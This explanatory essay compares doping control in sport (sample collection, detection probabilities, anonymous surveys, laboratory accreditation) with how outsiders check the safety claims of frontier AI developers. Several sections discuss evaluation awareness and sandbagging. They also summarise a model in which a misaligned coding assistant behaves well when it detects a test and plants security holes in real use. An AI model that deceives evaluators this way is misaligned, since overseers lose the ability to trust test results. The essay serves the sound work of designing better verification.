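# What anti-doping testing can teach about verifying the safety claims of frontier AI developers

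## How doping control works, and what checking an AI safety claim involves

Sports bodies use doping control to find out whether athletes have taken banned drugs or used banned methods such as blood transfusion. Officials collect urine or blood, laboratories analyze it, and panels decide the consequences of a positive result. The system took its present form after 1999, when governments and the Olympic movement set up the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) to write common rules for all sports and accredit the laboratories. Athletes often have a strong motive to cheat, and some have expert help.

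The companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, have a related credibility problem. When they release a model, they publish statements about its safety, such as that it cannot help anyone develop a new biological weapon or that its filters stop misuse. A safety claim here is a checkable statement about a model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards, or about the developer's own safety practices. Developers have a lot of money at stake in these claims, and outsiders can mostly check only what the developers let them see. Sport has decades of experience, much of it bad, in checking what interested parties say about themselves. Little published work compares the two fields, so most parallels between them are inferences from evidence gathered for other purposes.

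### One urine sample

Suppose a national anti-doping organization, which runs testing in one country, wants to test a professional cyclist at home in the off-season. (At a big race, the event organizer or the sport's international federation might order the test instead.) The organization selects her using a testing plan based on the doping risk in her sport, the time of year, her past results and any tip-offs. It knows where to find her because top athletes must file their whereabouts in advance, including one hour each day when they promise to be at a stated place.

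A doping control officer arrives without warning and keeps the cyclist in sight until she can give a sample. An officer of the same sex watches the urine leave her body, because athletes have used hidden bags of other people's urine. The cyclist chooses a sealed kit and divides the sample herself, pouring at least 30 milliliters into the bottle marked B and at least 60 into the bottle marked A. The caps lock, and nobody should be able to open them without leaving visible damage. The officer checks that the urine is not too dilute, both of them sign a form, and the bottles travel to the laboratory under a code number instead of the cyclist's name. From this point the paperwork forms a chain of custody, a record showing that the sample tested is the one collected and that nobody altered it on the way.

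The laboratory, which must hold WADA's accreditation, opens the A sample and keeps the B sample sealed. It screens the urine for hundreds of substances, chiefly with chromatography, which separates the compounds in a mixture, and mass spectrometry, which identifies them by the masses of their molecules and fragments. If the screen shows signs of a banned substance, the analysts take a fresh portion from the A bottle and run a second, more specific test. If that is also positive, they report an adverse finding, a statement that the sample contains a banned substance or its traces.

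The laboratory reports an adverse finding, which is not yet a rule violation, to WADA and to the organization that ordered the test. That organization checks whether the cyclist has permission to take the substance for medical reasons and whether any departure from procedure could explain the result. It then notifies her and, for steroids and many other substances, must suspend her immediately. She may ask the laboratory to open the B sample, and she or her representative may be present. If the B sample does not confirm the first result, the finding is dropped. If it does and she contests the charge, a hearing panel decides the case. She, her federation or WADA can appeal the decision, and in international cases the appeal goes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne.

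Most samples never get that far, because the laboratory finds nothing. The cyclist doesn't receive a certificate saying that she is clean, and the organization may keep the bottles for up to ten years and retest them with later methods.

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* has a separate article for each of these stages, and it lists several offenses besides a positive test. These include refusing to give a sample, repeated whereabouts failures, tampering, complicity in somebody else's doping, and retaliation against a person who reports it. On paper, an athlete gains nothing by evading the officer who comes to collect a sample.

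### WADA and the Code

Before WADA, the International Olympic Committee and each sport's federation had their own rules and good reasons to enforce them loosely. Tests cost money, suspended athletes went to court, and every scandal made the sport harder to sell. Governments had a different reason to be lenient, since a country that tested its own athletes strictly while its rivals did not would win fewer medals. This resembles the argument over whether one AI developer can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors, though the resemblance is an inference and the stakes are different.

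The deadlock broke after French police found a large stock of doping products in a Festina cycling team car three days before the 1998 Tour de France. The Olympic committee called a world conference in Lausanne in February 1999, hoping to lead whatever new agency came out of it, but government ministers there attacked its record. The compromise was WADA, a foundation established under Swiss law on November 10, 1999. The Olympic committee paid for the first two years. Since then, sport and governments have each supplied half the money and held half the board seats, because neither side trusted the other to run the agency.

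WADA works mainly through the Code, a rulebook that it first adopted in 2003 and that sports bodies sign. It collects few samples itself. More than 600 organizations have accepted the Code. Each signatory agrees to write the Code's provisions into its own rules, carry out the testing and education it is responsible for, honor other signatories' decisions, and let WADA monitor its compliance, with penalties if it does not comply. Governments commit themselves through a separate UNESCO convention instead of signing the Code. Sports federations pass the obligation down by requiring athletes to accept testing as a condition of competing.

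A new edition of the World Anti-Doping Code takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Sport Integrity Australia, the national anti-doping body, WADA's board approved it on December 5, 2025, and the reforms concern athletes' rights, the protection of minors, more flexible sanctions, the independence of anti-doping operations from sport, and greater use of intelligence alongside testing. Some cases will also be subject to review by an independent expert. In October 2026, Australia's parliament passed the act needed to bring the country's law into line. The basic sequence of selection, sealed bottles, laboratory analysis and hearing stays the same.

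### Who tests a frontier model

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a new model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply to use it. Anthropic published a system card with the release, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and its own safety judgments.

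One of those judgments, Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, will serve as an example throughout. CB-2 is the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, ties the lower threshold, CB-1, to the synthesis of non-novel weapons and CB-2 to novel weapons. The test for CB-2 is roughly whether the model could replace the very rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and deploy a new weapon.

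A company reaches such a conclusion largely by watching people use the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, presumably as harmless stand-ins for dangerous research. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes persistent failures of judgment: the model cited literature of only shallow relevance and mistook minor variations on existing work for novelty. Anthropic judged the model very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at telling which technical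 details matter.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of these cards at length, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but doubted the method. He writes that the numbers rise a little with each model and the developer then decides whether they have risen enough, without having made clear what higher number would have changed the answer. He expects that some model will one day bring a step change, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." The complaint is fair, and it is hard to see how a reader of the card could answer it, because an exercise like this one can measure how much a model helped but doesn't establish how much help would amount to expertise.

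The developer did all the testing described so far, but private evaluators also do some. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, examined Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. The agreement covered the model's ability to do AI research, so the result doesn't apply to biology. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR's observations date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early."

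METR's account of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, gives more detail about what an outside evaluator has to work with. METR (2026) relied primarily on material that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a small number of its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. This is a little like an anti-doping laboratory working mainly from the team doctor's files and running a few assays of its own. The comparison is too harsh on METR, because METR is open about the arrangement and a developer's files contain things that no outside test would reveal.

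Government institutes are the third group. Mowshowitz's walkthrough of the 5.2 card has a section on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute under alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its makers intend. Outside checking of biological risks is more limited. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let outsiders examine a near-final version for several other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks.

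*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry. Most third-party assessments use public information and public products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches the first. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two not yet feasible. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. WADA does something similar for laboratories, though the paper's summary draws its comparisons from consumer products, financial statements and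 food supply chains rather than sport.

### Four kinds of safety claim

What counts as checking a claim depends on the kind of claim. Claims can be roughly divided into four kinds, though this division is not standard.

The CB-2 judgment is a claim of the first kind, that a dangerous ability is absent. A single convincing demonstration of the ability would refute it. Failing to find the ability supports the claim only to the extent that the testers tried elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, time and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability. In one automated biology test of Mythos 5.1, the human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), worth about $50 at list price. Ten times the budget might have changed nothing, but an outsider cannot tell without a curve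 showing how the score changes with the budget.

Other claims say that a bad tendency is rare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers several models, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A single incident does not refute a claim of this kind, because checking it means estimating a rate. If an evaluator runs *n* independent trials of a model whose true rate of misbehavior is *p*, the chance of seeing no misbehavior is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest rate that remains plausible after *n* trials without misbehavior. Even 30,000 such trials therefore allow a rate of one in 10,000, which would mean 10,000 incidents a day for a model that handles a hundred million requests daily. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the trials as it does in use.

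A third kind of claim is that a safeguard works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Fable's additional safeguards prevent it from performing certain tasks in high-risk domains such as biology. The card for Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. Evaluators check such a claim by attacking the safeguard, but the result becomes outdated because other attackers keep trying after the evaluator's contract ends.

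The last kind of claim is that the developer followed a procedure, such as running a review before letting staff use a new model, or testing the same version that it later released. Records can settle these claims if they are complete and someone other than the developer can vouch for them. At first sight, doping control has the most to offer here, because much of its system, from the signed form to the numbered caps, exists to prove that people carried out the steps in the right order and on the right bottle.

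### Where the comparison strains

A doping laboratory tests for substances on a list that WADA publishes and revises every year. For a few substances, WADA also sets a numerical limit. The limit for salbutamol, an asthma drug, is 1,000 nanograms per milliliter of urine, and it is public before an athlete uses the inhaler. CB-2 has no such figure. The developer also writes the threshold, whereas athletes can't change WADA's list. The August risk report records an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, three months before the judgment on Mythos 5.2. The update doesn't necessarily indicate bad faith, since a threshold set before anyone has seen the capability will probably need correcting later.

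Showing that something is absent is harder than showing that it is present. A negative doping test means only that the laboratory did not find the listed substances in that bottle, and in sport it carries no further meaning. AI developers need their negative findings to mean much more, because they base decisions about release and safeguards on them. They also base some negative findings on earlier ones. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against the earlier model. This reasoning is sensible, but if the judgment about Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the one about Opus 5.5 may well be wrong too.

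The more serious error is also different. In sport, the B sample, the check for a medical exemption and the hearing all follow a positive result and protect an innocent athlete from a false accusation. With a biology threshold, the more serious error is a false all-clear, which a second test triggered only by a positive result would not catch. A literal B sample therefore seems a poor fit for AI. Storing samples, which lets testers recheck a negative result years later, seems a better model. Both points are inferences from the order of the steps in sport.

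The two cases also differ on consent. The cyclist commits an offense by refusing the officer, whereas METR got access to Mythos 5.2 through an agreement with the company it was assessing. According to Brundage and colleagues, deeper access usually works this way.

Unlike a sealed urine sample, an AI model can respond to the test. An athlete can time her doses, dilute her urine or swap it, and coaches or even governments may help her, but the sample itself can't try to affect the result. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may perform below its ability, which they call sandbagging. A developer could also arrange a poor performance itself, for example by handing over a weakened version of the model. The first numbered claim in Anthropic's risk report is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities," but the company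 acknowledges in the report's list of limitations that such capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. The report also has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment," which has no equivalent in doping control. An evaluator who gets a low score on a biology test can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacks the ability, the testers failed to draw it out, the developer held something back, or the model did.

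## Probability models and anonymous surveys of how much testing misses

A negative doping test is evidence that an athlete is clean, but its strength depends on the chance *p* that the test would catch her if she were doping. As with repeated trials of a model, *n* independent tests all miss a doping athlete with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching her at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

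Suppose an athlete uses a drug that is detectable on 3 days out of every 14, and the laboratory finds it 80 percent of the time when it is there. A test on a random day has a probability *p* = 3/14 × 0.8, or about 0.17, of catching her. One test would miss about five such dopers in six. Six tests a year would catch about 68 percent of them, and sixteen would catch about 95 percent.

But unlike the testers, she knows when she took the drug. If she can guess roughly when they will come and time her doses to suit, *p* may fall to 0.02, with only about one test in forty falling on a day when the drug is detectable. Six tests would then catch about 11 percent of dopers, and twelve would catch about 22 percent. Even fifty predictable tests a year would catch only about 64 percent, fewer than six random ones would.

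### Why testers arrive unannounced

This is why the officer who visited the cyclist gave no warning. An athlete who took something the night before could still avoid a surprise test by not answering the door. The daily hour that top athletes file in advance discourages this, because missed tests bring penalties, as *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* explains. Officers may also come at other times, and USADA, the American anti-doping agency, describes athletes as available for testing "every hour of every day."

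Around half of testing now happens out of competition. The International Testing Agency, or ITA (2025), collected more than 44,400 samples in 2024, 54.6 percent of them out of competition. AFLD's *Activity Report 2024* (2025) puts the share at 50 percent for the French national agency.

In practice the visits can be less surprising than the rules intend. *Anti-Doping Systems in Sports are Doomed to Fail* (Hermann and Henneberg, 2014) collects complaints from inside cycling. Chris Froome criticized a lack of testing over two weeks at a training camp, and Michael Ashenden, who sat on a panel that reviewed riders' blood records, noticed significant gaps between tests. Small doses further reduce the chance of detection. Ordinary doses of EPO, a hormone that raises the red blood cell count, stay detectable for 48 to 72 hours, but research cited in the paper found that very small doses can be detectable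 for as little as 12 hours. A rider who takes a small dose at bedtime may therefore test negative when testers arrive unannounced the next morning.

### What enough testing would cost

Hermann and Henneberg estimate a much lower chance of detection than the example above. They multiply four factors: the fraction of a week that the drug is detectable, the sensitivity of the test, how regularly the athlete dopes, and the expected number of tests per week. With a 48-hour window, 40 percent sensitivity, weekly doping and a test roughly every four weeks, the product is 2.9 percent. They call this the chance of detection in a single test and multiply it by twelve tests to get about 34 percent a year.

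The calculation mistakenly counts the frequency of testing twice, once in the 2.9 percent and again in the multiplication by twelve. The 2.9 percent is the chance that, in a given week, a doping athlete is both tested and caught. Without the frequency term, the same inputs give an 11.4 percent chance of detection per test, and by the formula above twelve tests would catch 77 percent of dopers. The mistake also invalidates the paper's most alarming inference, that every athlete could be doping in a sport where 2.9 percent of samples are positive. With the paper's inputs, about 11 percent of samples would be positive if every athlete doped.

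Their argument about cost is stronger. They estimate that detecting all doping would take 16 to 50 tests per athlete per year. At about €584 for a urine test, that averages €21,190 per athlete, or €84.8 million for Germany's roughly 4,000 athletes. The German agency's entire revenue in 2010 was €4.6 million. No finite number of random tests catches everybody, so a target of 95 percent makes more sense. With an 11.4 percent chance of detection per test, reaching that target takes 25 tests per athlete and costs about €58 million, excluding the officers and their travel. That is still nearly thirteen times the agency's revenue. By comparison, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that WADA has just approved its own budget of $56.3 million.

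The inputs are also debatable. The 40 percent sensitivity comes from work on growth hormone, which is hard to detect, while traces of some steroids last for almost three weeks. The cost of testing would therefore depend a lot on the drug.

If nobody can afford to catch most dopers, testing has to work mainly by deterring them. Lauritzen and Solheim, who work for Norway's anti-doping agency, argue in *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* (2024) that agencies should separate deterrence from detection. They repeat the range of 16 to 50 tests without noticing the problem behind it. For deterrence, they cite an estimate that athletes must believe they have at least a 30 percent chance of being punished. Regular, visible testing may be enough to create that belief. For detection, they advise agencies to "test smarter, not more," using tip-offs, performance data and past results.

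The worldwide figures give them some support. Between 2012 and 2019 the number of samples rose by 35 percent and the number of adverse findings by only 6 percent. Lauritzen and Solheim suggest that more testing may have deterred more athletes. The extra tests may equally have gone to athletes who weren't doping, or come when dopers expected them. The totals are consistent with all of these explanations.

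### Why organizers might not want to know

All of this assumes that the people who order the tests want to catch somebody. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp drop that assumption in *Nobody's Innocent* (2016). They model a game in which an athlete decides whether to dope, an organizer decides whether to test seriously, and customers (fans, sponsors and broadcasters) decide whether to keep supporting the sport.

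If customers always stay, the organizer wants to test dopers but doesn't want to waste money testing clean athletes, and the athlete wants to dope only if nobody tests. Neither has a choice that is always best, so both randomize. With the paper's example payoffs, the athlete dopes a quarter of the time.

If customers leave after a scandal, the organizer's payoff in the example from catching a doper falls from 8 to 4, while leaving the doper alone is worth 5. The organizer then does better by not testing, whatever the athlete does. The athlete expects this, so he dopes. Nobody tests him, and the customers see no scandal and stay. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no player would gain by acting differently. Yet the athlete and the organizer would both do better in a sport with clean athletes and real tests.

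The assumptions are fairly mild. Organizers prefer undiscovered doping to a scandal that drives away their customers. Testing costs money, and a test always catches an athlete who has doped, although the result holds for any error rate below one half. Customers can't tell a clean sport from an untested one, so they stay unless there is a scandal. Buechel and colleagues also model customers who estimate how much doping a season without a scandal might conceal. The athlete then dopes 59 percent of the time, which is better than always doping but still far worse than when customers don't care about doping.

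There is some evidence that customers do leave. A German public broadcaster stopped its live coverage of the 2007 Tour de France after a German rider's doping case, and the sponsors Phonak and Gerolsteiner quit cycling after cases in their own teams. Laboratories analyze more than a quarter of a million samples a year, so the prediction that nobody tests is literally false. But Buechel and colleagues mean that nobody tests seriously, which is harder to refute. An organizer who wants to look busy could keep *n* high in the detection formula and let *p* fall.

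If customers can see negative tests as well as scandals, there is also a clean equilibrium, in which organizers test because customers would leave a sport that didn't. In the example, a one-in-four chance of customers leaving is enough to make organizers test. But the doping equilibrium remains, because these customers prefer to stay whenever there is no scandal, so their threat to leave over missing tests isn't very credible. It would disappear only if customers insisted on seeing tests.

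An AI developer that tests its own model is in a position similar to the organizer's, because a bad result can delay a release. This comparison is an inference from the work of Buechel and colleagues, who extend their model to clothing and food companies. A system card that lists negative results and the testing effort behind each one provides the kind of disclosure needed in their model. But if customers and regulators treat a missing test the same as a clean result, the developer gains little by running the test.

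### Asking the athletes

Surveys are another way to find out how many athletes dope, but asking them directly doesn't work. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Striegel and colleagues in which only 0.2 percent of German elite athletes admitted doping when asked directly. The estimate was 6.8 percent among those who answered through a method that hid their individual answers.

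The best-known survey of this kind began in 2011, when WADA invited researchers to develop a way of measuring doping. They questioned 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar, and published the results in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018). *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same data, gives the exact procedure. A tablet asked each athlete to think of somebody whose date of birth they knew. If the date fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance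 or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and couldn't know which question it answered.

They could still work out the overall share who had doped. About a third of athletes get the birthday question, and half of those should say yes, or 16.5 percent of the whole sample. The other two-thirds get the doping question. If *y* is the share of all athletes who say yes and *d* is the share who doped, then *y* = 0.165 + 0.67*d*, and so *d* = (*y* − 0.165)/0.67.

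The estimate for Daegu was 43.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 39.4 to 47.9), and for Doha it was 57.1 percent (52.4 to 61.8). After allowing for athletes who might have misunderstood or ignored the instructions, the researchers concluded that the figures were at least 30 percent for Daegu and at least 45 percent for Doha.

Careless answers could have skewed the results. If every athlete tapped an answer at random, half would say yes and the formula would return 50 percent, which is close to both estimates. But nearly four in five athletes would have to answer at random to turn a true rate of 20 percent into 43.6 percent. The Doha survey also had a control question about dietary supplements, which gave 70.1 percent, about the same as the rate in other studies of elite athletes, but the Daegu survey had no such control.

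A second method used at the same two events raised the more serious challenge. Each athlete read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true half the time, so clean athletes should average two, and any excess over two should come from doping. The actual averages were 1.80 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha, which would put the share of athletes who had doped below zero.

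Petróczi and colleagues explained the shortfall by supposing that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked a low number to be safe. They estimated that 31.9 percent of the athletes in Daegu did this. After correcting for such answers, they estimated doping at 21.2 percent in Daegu and 10.6 percent in Doha. They warned against assuming that the higher of two estimates must be nearer the truth. Ulrich and colleagues replied that the athletes had to keep a running count and may have lost track. Their model allows for forgetting as well as deliberately answering low, and it gives much higher doping rates from the same answers.

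| Estimated share of athletes | Birthday-or-doping question | Counting method, Petróczi and colleagues | Counting method, Ulrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doping, Daegu | 43.6% | 21.2% | 36.7% |
| Doping, Doha | 57.1% | 10.6% | 39.9% |
| Supplements, Doha | 70.1% | 8.6% | 55.3% |

The bottom row is strong evidence against the low estimates, because hardly anyone believes that only 8.6 percent of elite athletes take supplements. But the two models fit the answers about equally well overall, so fit alone doesn't show which is right. There is also evidence against the high estimates. Petróczi and colleagues cite a later comparison by James and colleagues, in which the two methods agreed closely on supplements thought to boost hormones (59.4 and 62.6 percent) but still differed widely on doping (55.4 and 12.8 percent). Andrea Petróczi helped invent the counting method and also co-wrote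 the 2018 paper, so this is partly a dispute between former collaborators over whose method works.

Most other surveys come out lower. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, pooled 34 studies with 46,052 participants and estimated that 14.1 percent of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year. The team overlaps with Petróczi's. The samples range from world-class athletes to schoolboys and come mostly from Europe, so a lower figure than Daegu's is no surprise. In the studies that checked, an average of 29 percent of respondents hadn't followed the instructions. With that much noise, none of these estimates is precise to a decimal place.

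### Why fewer than 1 percent of samples are positive

AFLD, citing WADA, puts the worldwide share of adverse findings in 2022 at 0.77 percent. The 2023 share comes to about 0.8 percent, based on 2,301 adverse findings (SwimSwam, *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases As Testing Numbers Increased*) and a 12.5 percent increase (Athletics Africa, *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*) from the 256,770 samples in 2022 (WADA, *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures*, 2024). *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that 0.5 percent of tests were positive in Daegu and 3.6 percent in Doha, the two surveyed events. Even the lower end of Petróczi and colleagues' interval for Daegu, 9.7 percent, is about twenty times the share of positive tests there.

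The survey counts people over a year and the laboratories count samples, so the gap between their figures doesn't show that testing misses nineteen or more dopers in twenty. If 100 athletes each take six random tests and ten of them dope, with *p* at 0.17, testing catches about seven of the ten. Yet only about ten of the 600 samples are positive, or 1.7 percent, and fewer if officials suspend athletes after their first positive.

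The survey also asked about knowing use, while an adverse finding may come from a contaminated supplement or a medicine the athlete had permission to take. And an athlete who stopped doping eleven months ago should answer yes to the survey, though her urine would be clean today.

The share of positive samples is roughly the share of tested athletes who dope, multiplied by *p*. A worldwide share of 0.8 percent could therefore mean that about 5 percent of tested athletes dope and *p* is 0.17, or that 40 percent dope and have learned to keep *p* down to 0.02. Laboratory figures can't show which is true, and this is the best reason to run surveys despite their faults.

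National figures are ambiguous in the same way. National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report* cites WADA figures showing that India had 260 adverse findings from 7,113 samples in 2024, or 3.6 percent. *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025) gives 43 from 24,214 for China, or 0.2 percent. The difference could mean that Indian athletes dope more often, or that India is better at choosing whom to test and when.

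### When more tests of a model add nothing

The detection formula assumes that tests are independent, and tests of an AI model often aren't. An evaluator who runs the same kind of prompt ten thousand times repeats any flaw in the prompt each time. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the method is blind to some behavior, so that no number of tests would reveal it, and that otherwise each test catches it with probability *p*. The chance of detection after *n* tests is then (1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*), which can never exceed 1 − *q*. With *q* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.17, the chance of detection is 47 percent after six tests and 70 percent after either sixty or six thousand. Drug testing in sport has the same ceiling when athletes use a drug that laboratories don't yet know to look for.

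*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a safety argument weakens if the tests might be unable to detect the problem. In its example, a company thinks its coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned one would prefer to write code with security holes once it is in use. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it passes all of them. If a misaligned assistant would misbehave on 1 percent of tasks, independently each time, passing every test cuts the chance that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the tests can't detect the problem, the chance of misalignment can't fall below about 1 in 10, even after a million tests.

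Kovařík and colleagues are mainly concerned that tests may miss problems because the assistant acts strategically, or at least as if it did. If it can always tell a test from real use, it behaves well in every test, and the results reveal nothing about what it will do afterward. They compare this to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests. Such tests can still show that an assistant has at least a certain ability, because it can't fake a success.

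If the assistant can never tell tests from real use, testing works surprisingly well. The assistant has to choose one rate of misbehavior for both, and a high rate would get it caught. In the simplest version of the probability model, its best choice is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. The company then catches it 63 percent of the time. When it escapes detection, it plants only about 10 security holes in 10,000 uses. Testing therefore also restrains an assistant that it fails to catch, much as doping control is meant to do with athletes.

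The in-between case is less intuitive. If real use often contains some giveaway that no test would contain, the assistant does best to behave until it sees that giveaway, and extra tests achieve nothing. If instead most tests contain a giveaway, an input without one is probably real, so the assistant may misbehave on it, and the few realistic tests can catch it. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into such simple models, and experiments are needed to determine how much evaluation awareness real models have. Still, the in-between case resembles the cyclist's situation, because an officer who has just left is a giveaway that she probably has a few safe days.

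The counterpart of a no-notice test for an AI model would be an input that looks exactly like ordinary use. An evaluator could also test the released product through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer. METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 were arranged in advance, but METR could read the model's reasoning, which an ordinary customer may not be able to do. Evaluators probably need both kinds of access.

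### What could play the survey's part

Researchers have some idea of how much doping tests miss because they have also measured doping in another way. A second measure for AI would have to fail for different reasons than pre-release tests do. The suggestions below are inferences from the sporting case.

Failures discovered after release could help estimate how much a developer's tests miss. Suppose that users and outside researchers report 30 distinct kinds of failure in the year after a release, and the developer's tests had already found 10 of them. This suggests that the tests caught roughly a third of all the kinds there were to find. If the tests had found 40 kinds altogether, a reasonable estimate of the total is 120. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from two separate catches. The estimate will be too low if the developer and outsiders tend to notice the same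 obvious failures, and it leaves out any that neither can detect. It would be close to useless for a claim like Anthropic's about CB-2, because someone who got help with a novel weapon wouldn't report it.

The survey could also transfer fairly directly, with the developer's employees in place of the athletes. The sensitive question might be whether, in the past 12 months, they had seen a test result that contradicted a safety claim their company had published. Employees can't reveal a model's ability if nobody has found it, so the survey would mostly check claims about procedure and honest reporting. It would also need many respondents. The Daegu estimate, with about 1,200 athletes, had a margin of roughly 4 points either way. With 200 employees and a true rate of 10 percent, the interval would run from about 1 to 19 percent. The method therefore suits a whole company, or several companies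 together, better than one safety team.

Anyone who runs such a survey should include a control question with a known answer, because much of the argument over the 2011 results was about supplements. They should also decide in advance who will publish the results. The Daegu and Doha results stayed under embargo until 2016, by which time some had already appeared in the *New York Times* and on the website of a British parliamentary committee.

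## Blind samples and the accreditation of laboratories

A laboratory can miss a drug that is in the sample. The example in the previous section assumed that it detects the drug 80 percent of the time, a figure chosen for illustration. WADA tries to measure the real figure by sending laboratories samples whose contents it knows, and it can withdraw accreditation from laboratories that get too many wrong. Evaluators of frontier AI models face no comparable routine test. When METR or a government institute finds nothing alarming in a model, outsiders have little idea how likely the evaluator was to find a problem if there was one.

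### Two layers of accreditation

A doping laboratory needs two accreditations. The first is to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A national accreditation body inspects the laboratory and checks, for example, that it has validated its methods, trained its staff and kept proper records. Nothing in the standard is specific to doping. The second accreditation comes from WADA, which adds its own rules and tests. WADA describes the two inspections as complementary, and assessors sometimes carry them out together.

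The second layer is hard to enter. Under WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025), which takes effect with the new Code, an applicant needs letters from sports bodies promising at least 3,000 samples a year, and a host organization that guarantees three years of funding. Its country must have a sound national testing program and must have paid its contribution to WADA. WADA's executive committee may still refuse, for instance because the region doesn't need another laboratory. A successful applicant then trains under an accredited laboratory and tests several rounds of trial samples before it may test any athletes for anti-doping organizations. Few laboratories gain accreditation. When one in Shanghai did in December 2025, China became only the fourth country with two accredited laboratories, according to China Daily's *Shanghai Anti-Doping Lab earns WADA accreditation* (2025).

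A laboratory can lose its WADA accreditation and keep its ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. When WADA suspended the laboratory in Bloemfontein, South Africa, in 2024, its host, the University of the Free State, said it would continue its ISO/IEC 17025 work and send WADA's samples elsewhere. The reverse does not hold, because losing the ISO accreditation is itself a ground for WADA to suspend a laboratory.

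### Samples with known answers

WADA tests laboratories through its External Quality Assessment Scheme. WADA's *ISL* (2021), the edition of the laboratory standard in force through December 2026, requires each laboratory to analyze at least twenty proficiency tests a year, meaning samples with a known answer. At least fifteen of these are blind, because the laboratory knows that WADA's supplier sent them but not what is in them. At least five are double-blind. An anti-doping organization sends them with its ordinary samples, and the laboratory can't tell them apart. The 2027 edition leaves the numbers to a separate technical document.

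Some samples are blank, while others contain a banned substance or something that dilutes the urine or masks a drug. WADA prefers urine from volunteers who have taken the drug in a controlled study, because the body breaks a drug down into a pattern of products that is hard to imitate by adding chemicals to clean urine.

A laboratory that knows it is being tested may try harder than usual. WADA therefore forbids laboratories to tune their instruments specially for the samples used to test them, or to discuss the blind ones with each other before the results are in. Laboratories may consult each other about a double-blind sample, as they would about a difficult sample from an athlete, but one that works out that the sample is a test must not tell the others. Evaluation awareness in an AI model raises the same worry, except that here the tester might behave differently when tested.

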